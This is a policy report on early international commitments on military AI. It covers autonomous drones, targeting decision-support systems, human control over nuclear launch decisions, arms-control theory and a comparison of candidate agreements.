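# Early agreements on responsible military AI and how to build on them

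## What an agreement on military AI covers

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed human sight or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage, ranking possible targets or sorting radar signals. An agreement on military AI is a commitment by states about how they will build or use such software. Governments have discussed rules for more than a decade, mostly for weapons that attack without a human's approval, and they still disagree about most of these rules. Even rival states have supported a few narrow commitments, the best known of which is that humans will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

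In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that this could cause confusion, because researchers already use the term for a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at every task. The order changes only the label. Marine Corps guidance applies "SI" to the same technologies that US law defines as AI and leaves the rules on responsible use unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Anyone drafting an agreement with the United States would do well to define the systems it covers by what they do.

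### Four uses behind one phrase

"AI in the military domain", the usual phrase at the United Nations, covers at least four uses with different risks. A proposal that does not specify which uses it addresses can lead to disputes between people who are thinking of different systems.

An autonomous weapon system, once a human has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Turkish news channel Anews explains that the operator may not know which target the weapon will hit, or when or where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

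On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that human operators sent the drone towards the area and that it then picked its own target, most likely the propane tanks. Investigators found commercial Nvidia minicomputers in the debris of this and other drones, which had no communication antennas. These claims come from Ukraine's military and its investigators, who are a party to the war, and accounts differ on the details. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report that relays the New York Times, says the drone crashed into a wall and its debris killed the three. If the investigators are right, Russia has now used a system that finds, selects and attacks targets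 by itself. An earlier report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had found no such system on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026).

A decision-support system is software that helps a human decide by analysing data or recommending actions, such as striking a particular target. The United States relied on one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), when Maven detects a threat, it assesses the available forces and gives a commander options for a strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck with Maven's help at more than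 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) noted that humans still made the decision to fire. But a thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets in parallel, so this is not the time anyone had for each decision. Still, the pace suggests that human involvement resolves fewer concerns than it first appears to. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had mostly worked as programmed, and that the humans behind it may have been unable to keep up.

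Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state receives warning of a nuclear attack and orders and controls the use of its own nuclear weapons. AI use here is less advanced and harder to see from outside. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to build a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software should merge radar, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats, display the result within five seconds, preferably two, and produce alerts with a confidence score for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The unit describes a tool for missile threats in general, but Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, connects it with the modernisation of US nuclear early warning,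 where human operators still interpret what the sensors pick up. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), judge that nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon for now, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3.

Military AI also includes logistics and administration. In 2025 HII, a shipbuilder for the US Navy, was working with the software firm C3 AI on algorithms to schedule work in its shipyards, which its staff did with spreadsheets and conversations, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How AI Is Revolutionizing Defense*. Few people want international rules on this kind of scheduling, but a text on "military AI" without further qualification would cover it and give every defence ministry an easy reason to object.

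These are four uses, not four kinds of product. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives service members access to commercial AI models. During the Iran war, Maven's users could also question that system in ordinary language through a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude. A rule that applied to the model would affect both paperwork and targeting.

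### One drone strike under three kinds of control

Most proposals on autonomous weapons and nuclear command centre on human judgement and control, a general term for required human involvement in the use of force. Governments have competing official wordings for it. Engineers and officers more often describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the usual definition to a 2012 Pentagon policy. Under that definition, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each specific target.

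Suppose that a small attack drone is flying towards a road on which the enemy brings up ammunition by truck.

With a human in the loop, the operator watches the video, picks one truck and orders the strike. Many Ukrainian drones work roughly like this, but with an added feature called target lock. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes how it works. The operator marks the truck for the drone's camera, and the guidance software keeps steering towards it even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. The strike meets the Pentagon's definition because a human chose the target. But once the link is gone, nobody can call off the strike, even if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

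With a human on the loop, a drone scans a road, selects a truck and starts its dive on its own. The operator watches on a screen and can stop the attack, but if the operator does nothing, the drone hits the truck. This supervision requires enough time to intervene and a working link, which jamming can cut at any moment. The drone must then either break off or continue, and if it continues, there is no longer a human on the loop in any useful sense. A commitment that accepts supervision as sufficient needs to specify whether the weapon must break off or continue when the link is lost.

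With a human out of the loop, the operator launches the drone towards a stretch of road and has no further part in the attack. The Zaporizhzhia strike was of this kind if the investigators are right. Ukraine seems to have tried the same thing. Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, which relays New Scientist, reports a claim by a developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, that ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode hunted near Bakhmut with no video feed and no link to their operators. The evidence is his word and a later survey by piloted drones, which he says found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. The test was not repeated because Ukrainian rules require a human to make the final decision to strike.

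A government could describe all three versions of the attack as "under human control", because in each a person launched the drone and decided roughly where it would go.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to attacks that use AI, and three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires an attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing the moment and the weapon with care, and calling off a strike when the facts change.

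These duties fall on states and on the people who plan and order attacks. Software can match the shape of a truck to the pictures in its training data, but the commander has to find out whether trucks on this road carry ammunition or flour. The three versions of the drone strike differ mainly in when the commander can do so. An operator who picks a single truck can weigh what is around it at that moment. A commander who launches a drone into an area has to make the same judgement in advance, for every truck the drone might meet. In practice, this is the problem the International Committee of the Red Cross raised when it warned, as Anews reports, that attackers will struggle to comply with the law if they cannot predict and limit a weapon's effects.

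Decision support raises the same problem at an earlier stage. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites it as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The legal duty to take precautions already requires this verification.

In December 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from before design to decommissioning. Governments still disagree about whether existing law is adequate or autonomous weapons need new binding rules. An agreement that creates no new duties may still add something if it spells out how a military has to meet the existing ones.

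### From a statement to a treaty

States can make the same promise in several legal forms. The least binding is a unilateral statement, in which one government declares its own policy. India's foreign secretary made one in February 2026 when he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. A government can drop or reword such a statement without anyone else's consent.

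A political commitment is a state's public promise that is not legally binding. A unilateral statement can count as one, but diplomats usually use the term for a text that several states adopt together, such as the joint affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that breaks a political commitment loses some of its reputation but cannot be taken to court for it. Many of the commitments that rivals can agree on are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misreading a rival without limiting anyone's weapons. Examples include notification and hotlines.

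A UN General Assembly resolution records what a majority of states think and recommends action, but it is not law, however strongly it is worded. Resolution 79/239, for example, "encourages" states to hold exchanges and "calls upon" them to share knowledge voluntarily. Its firmer instructions concern the UN's own work, such as preparing a report from the Secretary-General and putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

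A treaty is legally binding, but only on the states that join it. Diplomats therefore argue much harder over the wording of a treaty than of a declaration, and the states with the most to give up often don't join.

The voting rule matters as much as the form. Under consensus a text passes only if no participant objects, so one government can block what all the others want, and whatever does pass has at least the acquiescence of the major powers. Under majority voting the objectors lose the vote and then carry on as before. Three venues come up again and again in the diplomacy of military AI:

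- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its 128 parties add rules in the form of protocols, for example on mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, and in November 2026 they gave their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE) two more years to work out an instrument, without settling its legal form.
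- The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, in which every member state has a seat. It votes on draft resolutions by majority before they go to the full Assembly.
- REAIM is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Governments that attend can endorse a closing document, which is a political commitment.

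A large majority can pass a resolution at the United Nations without winning over the major powers. In 2025 a follow-up to resolution 79/239 passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Sponsors sometimes weaken a text to try to avoid such a split. A 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons won 166 votes but set up consultations instead of treaty talks, because a few states, above all the United States, opposed negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Passing similar resolutions year after year does not end the disagreement either. In October 2026 the First Committee backed a Japanese resolution for the abolition of nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with China and Russia against and the United States abstaining.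 Such a resolution has now passed for 33 years in a row, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### What makes a first agreement easy

An easy first agreement concerns one decision, system or procedure that all sides can name. It does not require any government to scrap a weapon or abandon a plan that it values. It also has the support of the states whose conduct is at stake, including the rivals that trust each other least. A text with 167 supporters does not meet this last condition if the two largest nuclear powers vote against it.

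Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons comes close to meeting all three conditions. China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have each affirmed some version of it.

However, commitments that are easy to sign tend to require little of states beyond what they would have done anyway. Despite the statements on nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice. A president could keep the promise as written and still decide within minutes, based on a machine's confidence score that no adviser had time to question. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore argues that states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

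Scharre and Depp are kinder to the early statements. In War on the Rocks, they call China's public agreement with the United States in 2024 a valuable first step, but add that much work remains. The two judgements are compatible. A shallow agreement can be worth having if it gives rivals shared wording to build on, but most of its value then depends on whether anyone does. One test of a draft is whether readers can name an officer, programme or procedure that would have to change in the month after signature, which is hard to do for the nuclear promise as it stands.

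## Choosing which commitment to seek first

Governments and outside experts have at least five candidates for a first agreement on military AI. States could promise that only humans will decide to launch nuclear weapons, or bar AI systems from starting an attack on another state's nuclear command systems. They could require human judgement and control over lethal force in general. They could agree to test their systems and review their legality before use. They could also agree to tell rivals about accidents that involve AI.

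Diplomats rarely have time to pursue all five commitments at once. To rank them, a proposer has to estimate how likely the states that matter are to accept and keep each one, and how much would change if they did. The more likely states are to accept a commitment, the less it tends to change, because governments most readily accept what requires the least of them.

### Desirability and feasibility

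*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, compares attempts to restrain weapons, from the medieval Church's ban on the crossbow to the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. It counts an attempt as a success only if states held back, whatever they had signed. It explains the successes and failures by how desirable and how feasible each restraint was.

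Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which can mean cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate harm to civilians or a threat to political order or stability. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons do far more harm than poison gas, but they also give a state a decisive advantage, so the states that have them keep them. Gas is useful too, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. But for most states, the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation in kind outweigh its usefulness.

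The feasibility of a commitment depends on whether it clearly separates what is permitted from what is forbidden, whether armed forces can follow it in practice, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many states have to cooperate. "No gas" is a rule that every soldier understands. Early twentieth-century rules that let submarines and bombers attack some targets but not others broke down in wartime because the way crews used these weapons made the rules hard to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union kept some very complicated treaties, but these had only two parties and limited the weapons each could own in peacetime.

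Legal status seems to have made little or no difference to whether states kept a commitment. States broke binding treaties in both world wars and have kept some informal arrangements for decades. Fear of retaliation in kind did more to restrain them than fear of legal consequences. A proposer can therefore choose a commitment first and decide its legal form later. Which states take part matters more. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that one can hardly call a ban successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not.

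They think a general ban on AI is unachievable. A pledge of "no AI" would be as unclear as a pledge by the late nineteenth-century powers not to industrialise. Limits on specific uses are more promising, especially if they describe what a weapon is for and leave out technical details that may change. The ban on blinding lasers covers lasers intended to blind people permanently, and it has held. The 1899 Hague declaration banned gas in projectiles, but Germany released it from canisters in the First World War. Similarly, a pledge about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" should last longer than one that names a type of software.

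The framework works better as a checklist than as a formula, because it has no weights to show how far a clear rule makes up for poor verification. Scharre and Lamberth also judged past cases knowing how each had ended, and it is easy to find a weapon especially horrible once states have given it up. They admit that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. The framework also fits weapons better than procedures, because the lack of a hotline isn't horrible in the way a weapon can be. For testing or notification, the nearest equivalent is the accident that the procedure might prevent.

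### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree to arm less, when many would be better off if they did and kept the money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors sent to check for cheating tend to learn too much. A visit that proves that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also reveal how best to attack the base. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, can't be the whole explanation, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

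In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches and can respond with war or its own build-up. A deal has to meet two requirements. The first, which they call the transparency requirement, is that the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter cheating. This chance must be higher when a state could gain more, or gain faster, by cheating. The second, the security requirement, is that openness must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

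In a hypothetical case, a monitored state no longer gains from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent, and it can safely allow monitoring that is up to 80 per cent effective. Monitoring that is 60 to 80 per cent effective would then satisfy both states. If deterring cheating required 80 per cent and the monitored state could safely allow only 60 per cent, no arrangement would satisfy both, even though both would gain from a deal.

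States sometimes need no inspections because they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. In the model, the two states could always find a workable deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. The other information inspections would reveal therefore matters as much as how badly a state wants the weapon.

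Coe and Vaynman support this with documents from the interwar conferences, the Cold War and the inspections in Iraq before 2003. They note that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the trade-off between transparency and security may not have caused all of that spending, and none of the cases involved software.

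Still, the argument seems to apply especially to military AI. Coe and Vaynman expect checking to require more intrusion when a capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods. They say cyber weapons, for example, are harder to limit than warships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma for states that want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. An attack drone that needs an operator's approval and one that doesn't may have the same airframe, camera and computer. To tell them apart, an inspector might have to read the targeting software, which could also reveal how to fool it. And as Scharre and Lamberth point out, the owner could install different software after the inspector left.

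In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to a different kind of limit, on the computing power that the United States and China use to train advanced AI. Such a limit is easier to monitor than a rule about what software may do inside a command post, because large data centres are visible and need a lot of electricity. Better sensors won't necessarily make the software rule easier to agree on. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that improves monitoring can make agreements harder if it also improves espionage.

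If thorough checking is not feasible for most uses of military AI, a proposer should look for commitments that states have little reason to break.

### A model of the decision to join

A simple model shows how much trust a commitment requires. A state is deciding whether to join a rival in some restraint. If it complies, it loses C whatever the rival does. It gains B if the rival complies, but loses a further L if the rival cheats, because it has held back while the rival has not. The state believes the rival will comply with probability q.

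If the rival complies, the state ends up with B − C. If the rival cheats, it ends up with −L − C. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected value of

qB − (1 − q)L − C

The state joins if this is greater than zero, the value that the model assigns to staying out. Rearranged, the condition is

q > (C + L) / (B + L)

The values below are invented. Their units mean nothing, and only their relative size matters.

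| Commitment | B | C | L | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Limit on autonomous drones | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0.73 |
| The same drone limit, with quick detection and a right to leave at once | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| The same drone limit, with inspections that expose secrets worth 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.82 |

The nuclear pledge requires so little trust that a state could join even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. Avoiding an accidental nuclear war is worth a great deal, most leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves anyway, and a state that keeps humans in charge loses little if its rival secretly does not. To join the drone limit, a state would need to be almost 75% confident that its rival would comply, because it would give up a weapon that works under jamming and might then face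 an enemy that has kept it.

The last two rows show how much the terms of an agreement can matter. If a state can spot cheating early and leave at once, it loses less when the rival cheats, and the bar falls from 0.73 to 0.57. Inspections can make a state more or less willing to join. Suppose they would raise its confidence in its rival from 0.6 to 0.8, enough to clear the bar of 0.73. But if the state's own secrets leak to the inspectors, its cost rises from 3 to 4 and the bar rises to 0.82, so it still stays out. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between checking on a rival and exposing one's own secrets.

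Narrowing a difficult proposal, as drafters often do to rescue it, helps in the model only if the cost and the risk shrink faster than the benefit. If a narrower drone limit halves the benefit, the cost and the possible loss, the bar stays the same, but if the possible loss remains at 5 while the other two halve, the bar rises to 0.81. A good exception removes the part of a limit that heavily burdens armed forces and protects few people.

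A commitment has to be worthwhile for both rivals, given what each would gain and give up. A state that leads in autonomous drones gives up more by limiting them than one that is behind, so a proposal that seems generous to the state making it may be unacceptable to the other.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out domestic politics. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a full ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley recalls that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Domestic opponents of an agreement can always name another way to cheat and demand another safeguard. Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics less weight. In their view, these disputes arise because inspections are dangerous, and if inspections were safe, the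 sceptics could have as many as they wanted. That may hold for satellites and missile factories, but it is less convincing for a pledge about software, where even extensive access would leave room for doubt.

The analysis so far also leaves out third parties. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors have the technology and one defection gives others a reason to defect. Suppose a state has four rivals, believes each has a 0.9 chance of complying, and would suffer the full loss if any one of them cheated. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four comply is only about 0.66, which is too low to justify the drone limit.

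Vague wording makes it unclear what q refers to. Two governments may each believe that they are complying with a rule on "appropriate" human involvement and that the other is cheating. More monitoring can't resolve this dispute.

The model also takes the terms of the deal as given. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that each side's wish for the best terms competes with the gains they would share. Several motives can also lie behind B. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful limits on arms have tended to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. Two governments may sign the same text for incompatible reasons, which makes it easier to agree on and probably harder to build on later.

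### Five candidates compared

The table below compares the five candidates by cost and by three of Scharre and Lamberth's feasibility criteria. Scharre and Lamberth do not rate these candidates. The ratings are this report's rough application of their criteria, and informed readers will disagree with some of them.

| Commitment | Cost to a major power | Clarity of the line | States needed | Ease of checking |
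|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launch | Very low | High for the launch order, low for the warnings and advice behind it | The nine nuclear-armed states, though two or three could start | Very hard |
| No AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command systems | Low to medium | Medium: "initiated" and "nuclear command system" both need a definition | Nuclear-armed states and others with strong cyber forces | Hard: the victim may notice an attack but not whether a human ordered it |
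| Human judgement and control over force | High, above all where jamming cuts radio links | Low | Dozens, because armed drones are cheap and widespread | Very hard |
| Testing and legal review | Low to medium: staff, money and delay | Medium: a review either took place or did not, but its quality is debatable | One, and each further state helps | Medium for published procedures, hard for results |
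| Notification of AI incidents | Low: some embarrassment and some disclosure | Medium: depends on what counts as an incident | Two | Medium: a message is visible, but an unreported incident may not be |

A weakness in one column matters more for some commitments than for others, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. A commitment on nuclear launch is hard to check, because Scharre and Lamberth expect that a rival could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. But there is little cheating to detect as long as no leader wants to hand the launch decision to a machine. The same weakness is far more serious for a commitment to human judgement and control over force, because an army could win battles by secretly removing human control.

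The ban on AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command systems falls in between. A government would give up little by agreeing to it, since it could still order such an attack itself. The ban's scope would be harder to settle. A satellite may serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and a cyber tool that spreads by itself may reach a system that nobody meant to attack. Negotiators would have to agree on what the ban protects without giving each other a list of targets.

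Unlike the other commitments, testing and legal review hardly depend on reciprocity. A state benefits from learning before a war that its software mistakes buses for trucks, whether or not its rival also tests. In the model, the state gets most of B without the rival's help, and L is close to zero. Testing is therefore a good candidate for a first commitment where trust is lowest, but it is a poor way to build trust because rivals see little of the results.

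Notification needs only two states and places little burden on them. Its weakness is that silence may mean either that nothing happened or that something happened and the other side chose to hide it. A state that receives no message is still in roughly the same position as it would have been without the agreement, unless it has come to rely on the channel and takes silence as reassurance.

On these criteria, nuclear launch and notification look like the best places for rivals to start. Willing states can pursue commitments on testing at the same time. Human judgement and control over force looks like the worst first choice. A proposer who cares most about civilians in today's wars may still want to put it first, since nuclear pledges and hotlines don't protect people from drone strikes. The criteria measure how likely an agreement is to be reached and to last, not how much to value what it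 achieves. Still, it seems unwise to delay the easier commitments until states agree on the hardest one.

### Are easy agreements too shallow to matter?

The main objection to this ranking is that it favors commitments that require little of states. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the general form of this argument in response to a group of scholars who had found that states mostly keep their international agreements, with hardly any enforcement. Those scholars concluded that violations usually result from unclear texts, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that persuasion and technical help work better than punishment.

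Downs and his co-authors accept the record of compliance but reject the conclusion. They compare it to one drawn by a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals for its school orchestras. She counts about as few wrong notes at their concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may only show that they have picked agreements that were easy to keep.

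They argue that an agreement should be judged by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For example, an interim US–Soviet agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers, which required little of the United States because it was building none. The deeper an agreement is, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the threat needed to prevent it. In their hypothetical trade treaty between two countries, the threat of two rounds without cooperation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. The largest cut that any such threat can sustain is about 37 per cent, and that requires a threat to end cooperation forever.

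Downs and colleagues admit exceptions. The treaties on missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War demanded large cuts and had no provisions for enforcement. They are inclined to count these treaties as deep, but suspect that the cuts look deeper than they were because they are compared with the plans of a Soviet system that had ceased to exist. They have a point, though it also shows how hard depth is to measure, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without an agreement. They call their own estimates crude.

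The objection applies strongly to the nuclear pledge. The joining model gave it a bar of only 0.14, but the model assumes that a state that stays out gets nothing. Such a state still benefits if its rival keeps humans in charge for reasons of its own. If it is 90 per cent sure that the rival would do so anyway, staying out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. For a state that would otherwise have kept its own options open, joining is then better only if the pledge raises its confidence in the rival above 0.95. For a state that would have kept humans in charge anyway, joining has almost no downside, but also almost no benefit unless the pledge makes the rival more reliable. Coe and Vaynman leave such cases out of their analysis because no deal is needed to stop a state from arming if it would not arm anyway.

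This criticism applies less to notification. The theory of Downs and his co-authors concerns agreements that each side would like to break if it could get away with it. Other agreements solve coordination problems, in which both sides want the same outcome and need to know how the other will act. Two nuclear powers that both want to avoid accidental war are mostly in that position. A working telephone line between them may change the course of a crisis even if it requires no restraint from either side.

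The Cold War record gives this some support. According to a 2026 War on the Rocks article on confidence-building measures, Washington used its 1963 hotline with Moscow to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The article applies the same reasoning to the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. The channel does not limit anyone's technology and has no means of verification or enforcement, but it could make a dangerous misunderstanding less likely. The article also describes two weaknesses of such measures. States can easily abandon them, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, and talks about them can become an end in themselves.

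Agreements can also create shared expectations. Once rivals have publicly stated a limit, a departure from it is easier to recognise, which War on the Rocks suggests could serve as an early warning. An agreement may also make the next one easier. Scharre and Lamberth found that successful restraints often built on earlier ones, and even Downs and his co-authors allow that cooperation "may begin with agreements that require little enforcement". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments willing to sign one agreement are probably more willing to sign another anyway.

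A stronger reply is that a pledge's depth can change after states sign it. The nuclear pledge requires little restraint today because few leaders want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If warning times shrink, or a government comes to fear that a first strike would kill everyone entitled to order retaliation, automation may become tempting and the same pledge would start to require real restraint. Scharre and Lamberth note that banning a technology can be easier before armed forces depend on it, so states may do well to sign while the pledge requires little of them. But the argument of Downs and his co-authors would apply once the pledge became harder to keep. A pledge that states keep because it requires little may not survive that change unless they have already agreed on how to detect a breach and respond to it.

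China and the United States, among others, have already affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Another general declaration would add little unless it brought in nuclear-armed states that have not yet made that commitment or spelled out what human control requires. Between rivals, a notification channel would probably achieve more for the same diplomatic effort, because it would require each side to do something it does not do now.

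## Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons with humans

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, which collects these promises, lists none by Israel or North Korea. The seven differ about the warnings that reach a leader before the decision and the orders that go out afterwards, where AI is more likely to be used. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision. How much a new commitment would add therefore depends mostly on how far its wording extends beyond that decision.

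### The wording since 2021

In January 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any AI its strategic systems might contain. Both texts concern who is in charge, but neither mentions the information that person acts on.

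Two months later the United States, Britain and France went further. In a joint working paper, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This wording covers the warnings and advice that inform a decision as well as the orders that carry it out. They submitted the paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises these three, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states. The closing document of the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, which Pakistan also endorsed, repeats the phrase about human control.

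The 2022 paper by the US, the UK and France covered both informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account of the meeting adds "instead of AI", which makes the commitment clearer but does not broaden it. China had not joined the 2022 paper and may have agreed to this text only because it was narrower. The US Congress, however, addressed execution in its defence act for fiscal year 2025. The act requires "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which covers carrying out the president's orders but not the warnings that inform them.

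The table lists the main statements since then. All come from the Arms Control Association's collection except India's October 2026 statement, which News India Times (2026) reported.

| Date | State | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | China | Humans bear ultimate responsibility, and "all relevant weapons systems" are under human control |
| February and October 2026 | India | Humans take the decision to use nuclear weapons |
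| 2026, report to the NPT conference | France | Recalls the joint paper of 2022 |
| 2026, report to the NPT conference | Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026, report to the NPT conference | United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The American sentence in the 2026 report leaves out the words "all actions critical to". The new version could cover more, since it no longer exempts actions that aren't critical, or it could require less, since one officer somewhere in the process might count as the human in the loop. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old policy, which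 is probably right, but a negotiator should ask whether the meaning has changed.

Russia's sentence is the vaguest, because "a decisive role" has no clear definition. In an earlier comment to the United Nations, Russia itself objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not clearly define them.

The NPT conference might have merged some of these promises into a common text, but it ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. The promises remain separate national commitments with different scopes.

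### Three scopes and one false alarm

In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape onto a live computer in the US nuclear command system. The tape simulated the sensor data of a real attack and set off a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI that merged all early-warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A realistic exercise looks like an attack to anything that sees only the sensor data, so somebody has to check other sources.

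Suppose the same mistake happens today in a state that uses AI throughout its nuclear command system. The next table compares what three wordings would permit. "Launch decision" refers to the Biden–Xi sentence, "critical actions" to the 2022 paper, and "whole of NC3" to the language the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025.

| What the AI does | Launch decision | Critical actions | Whole of NC3 |
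|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules repairs to the radars | Permitted | Probably permitted | Permitted under human oversight |
| Reports the attack to the leader with no human check | Permitted | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Drafts options for a response | Permitted | Permitted if a human takes part | Permitted under human oversight |
| Fires the missiles on the leader's order, with no crew | Permitted | Forbidden | Unclear |
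| Decides to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The launch-decision wording rules out only what the last row describes. It still allows software to declare the attack real, select the options and, once the leader has said yes, fire the missiles.

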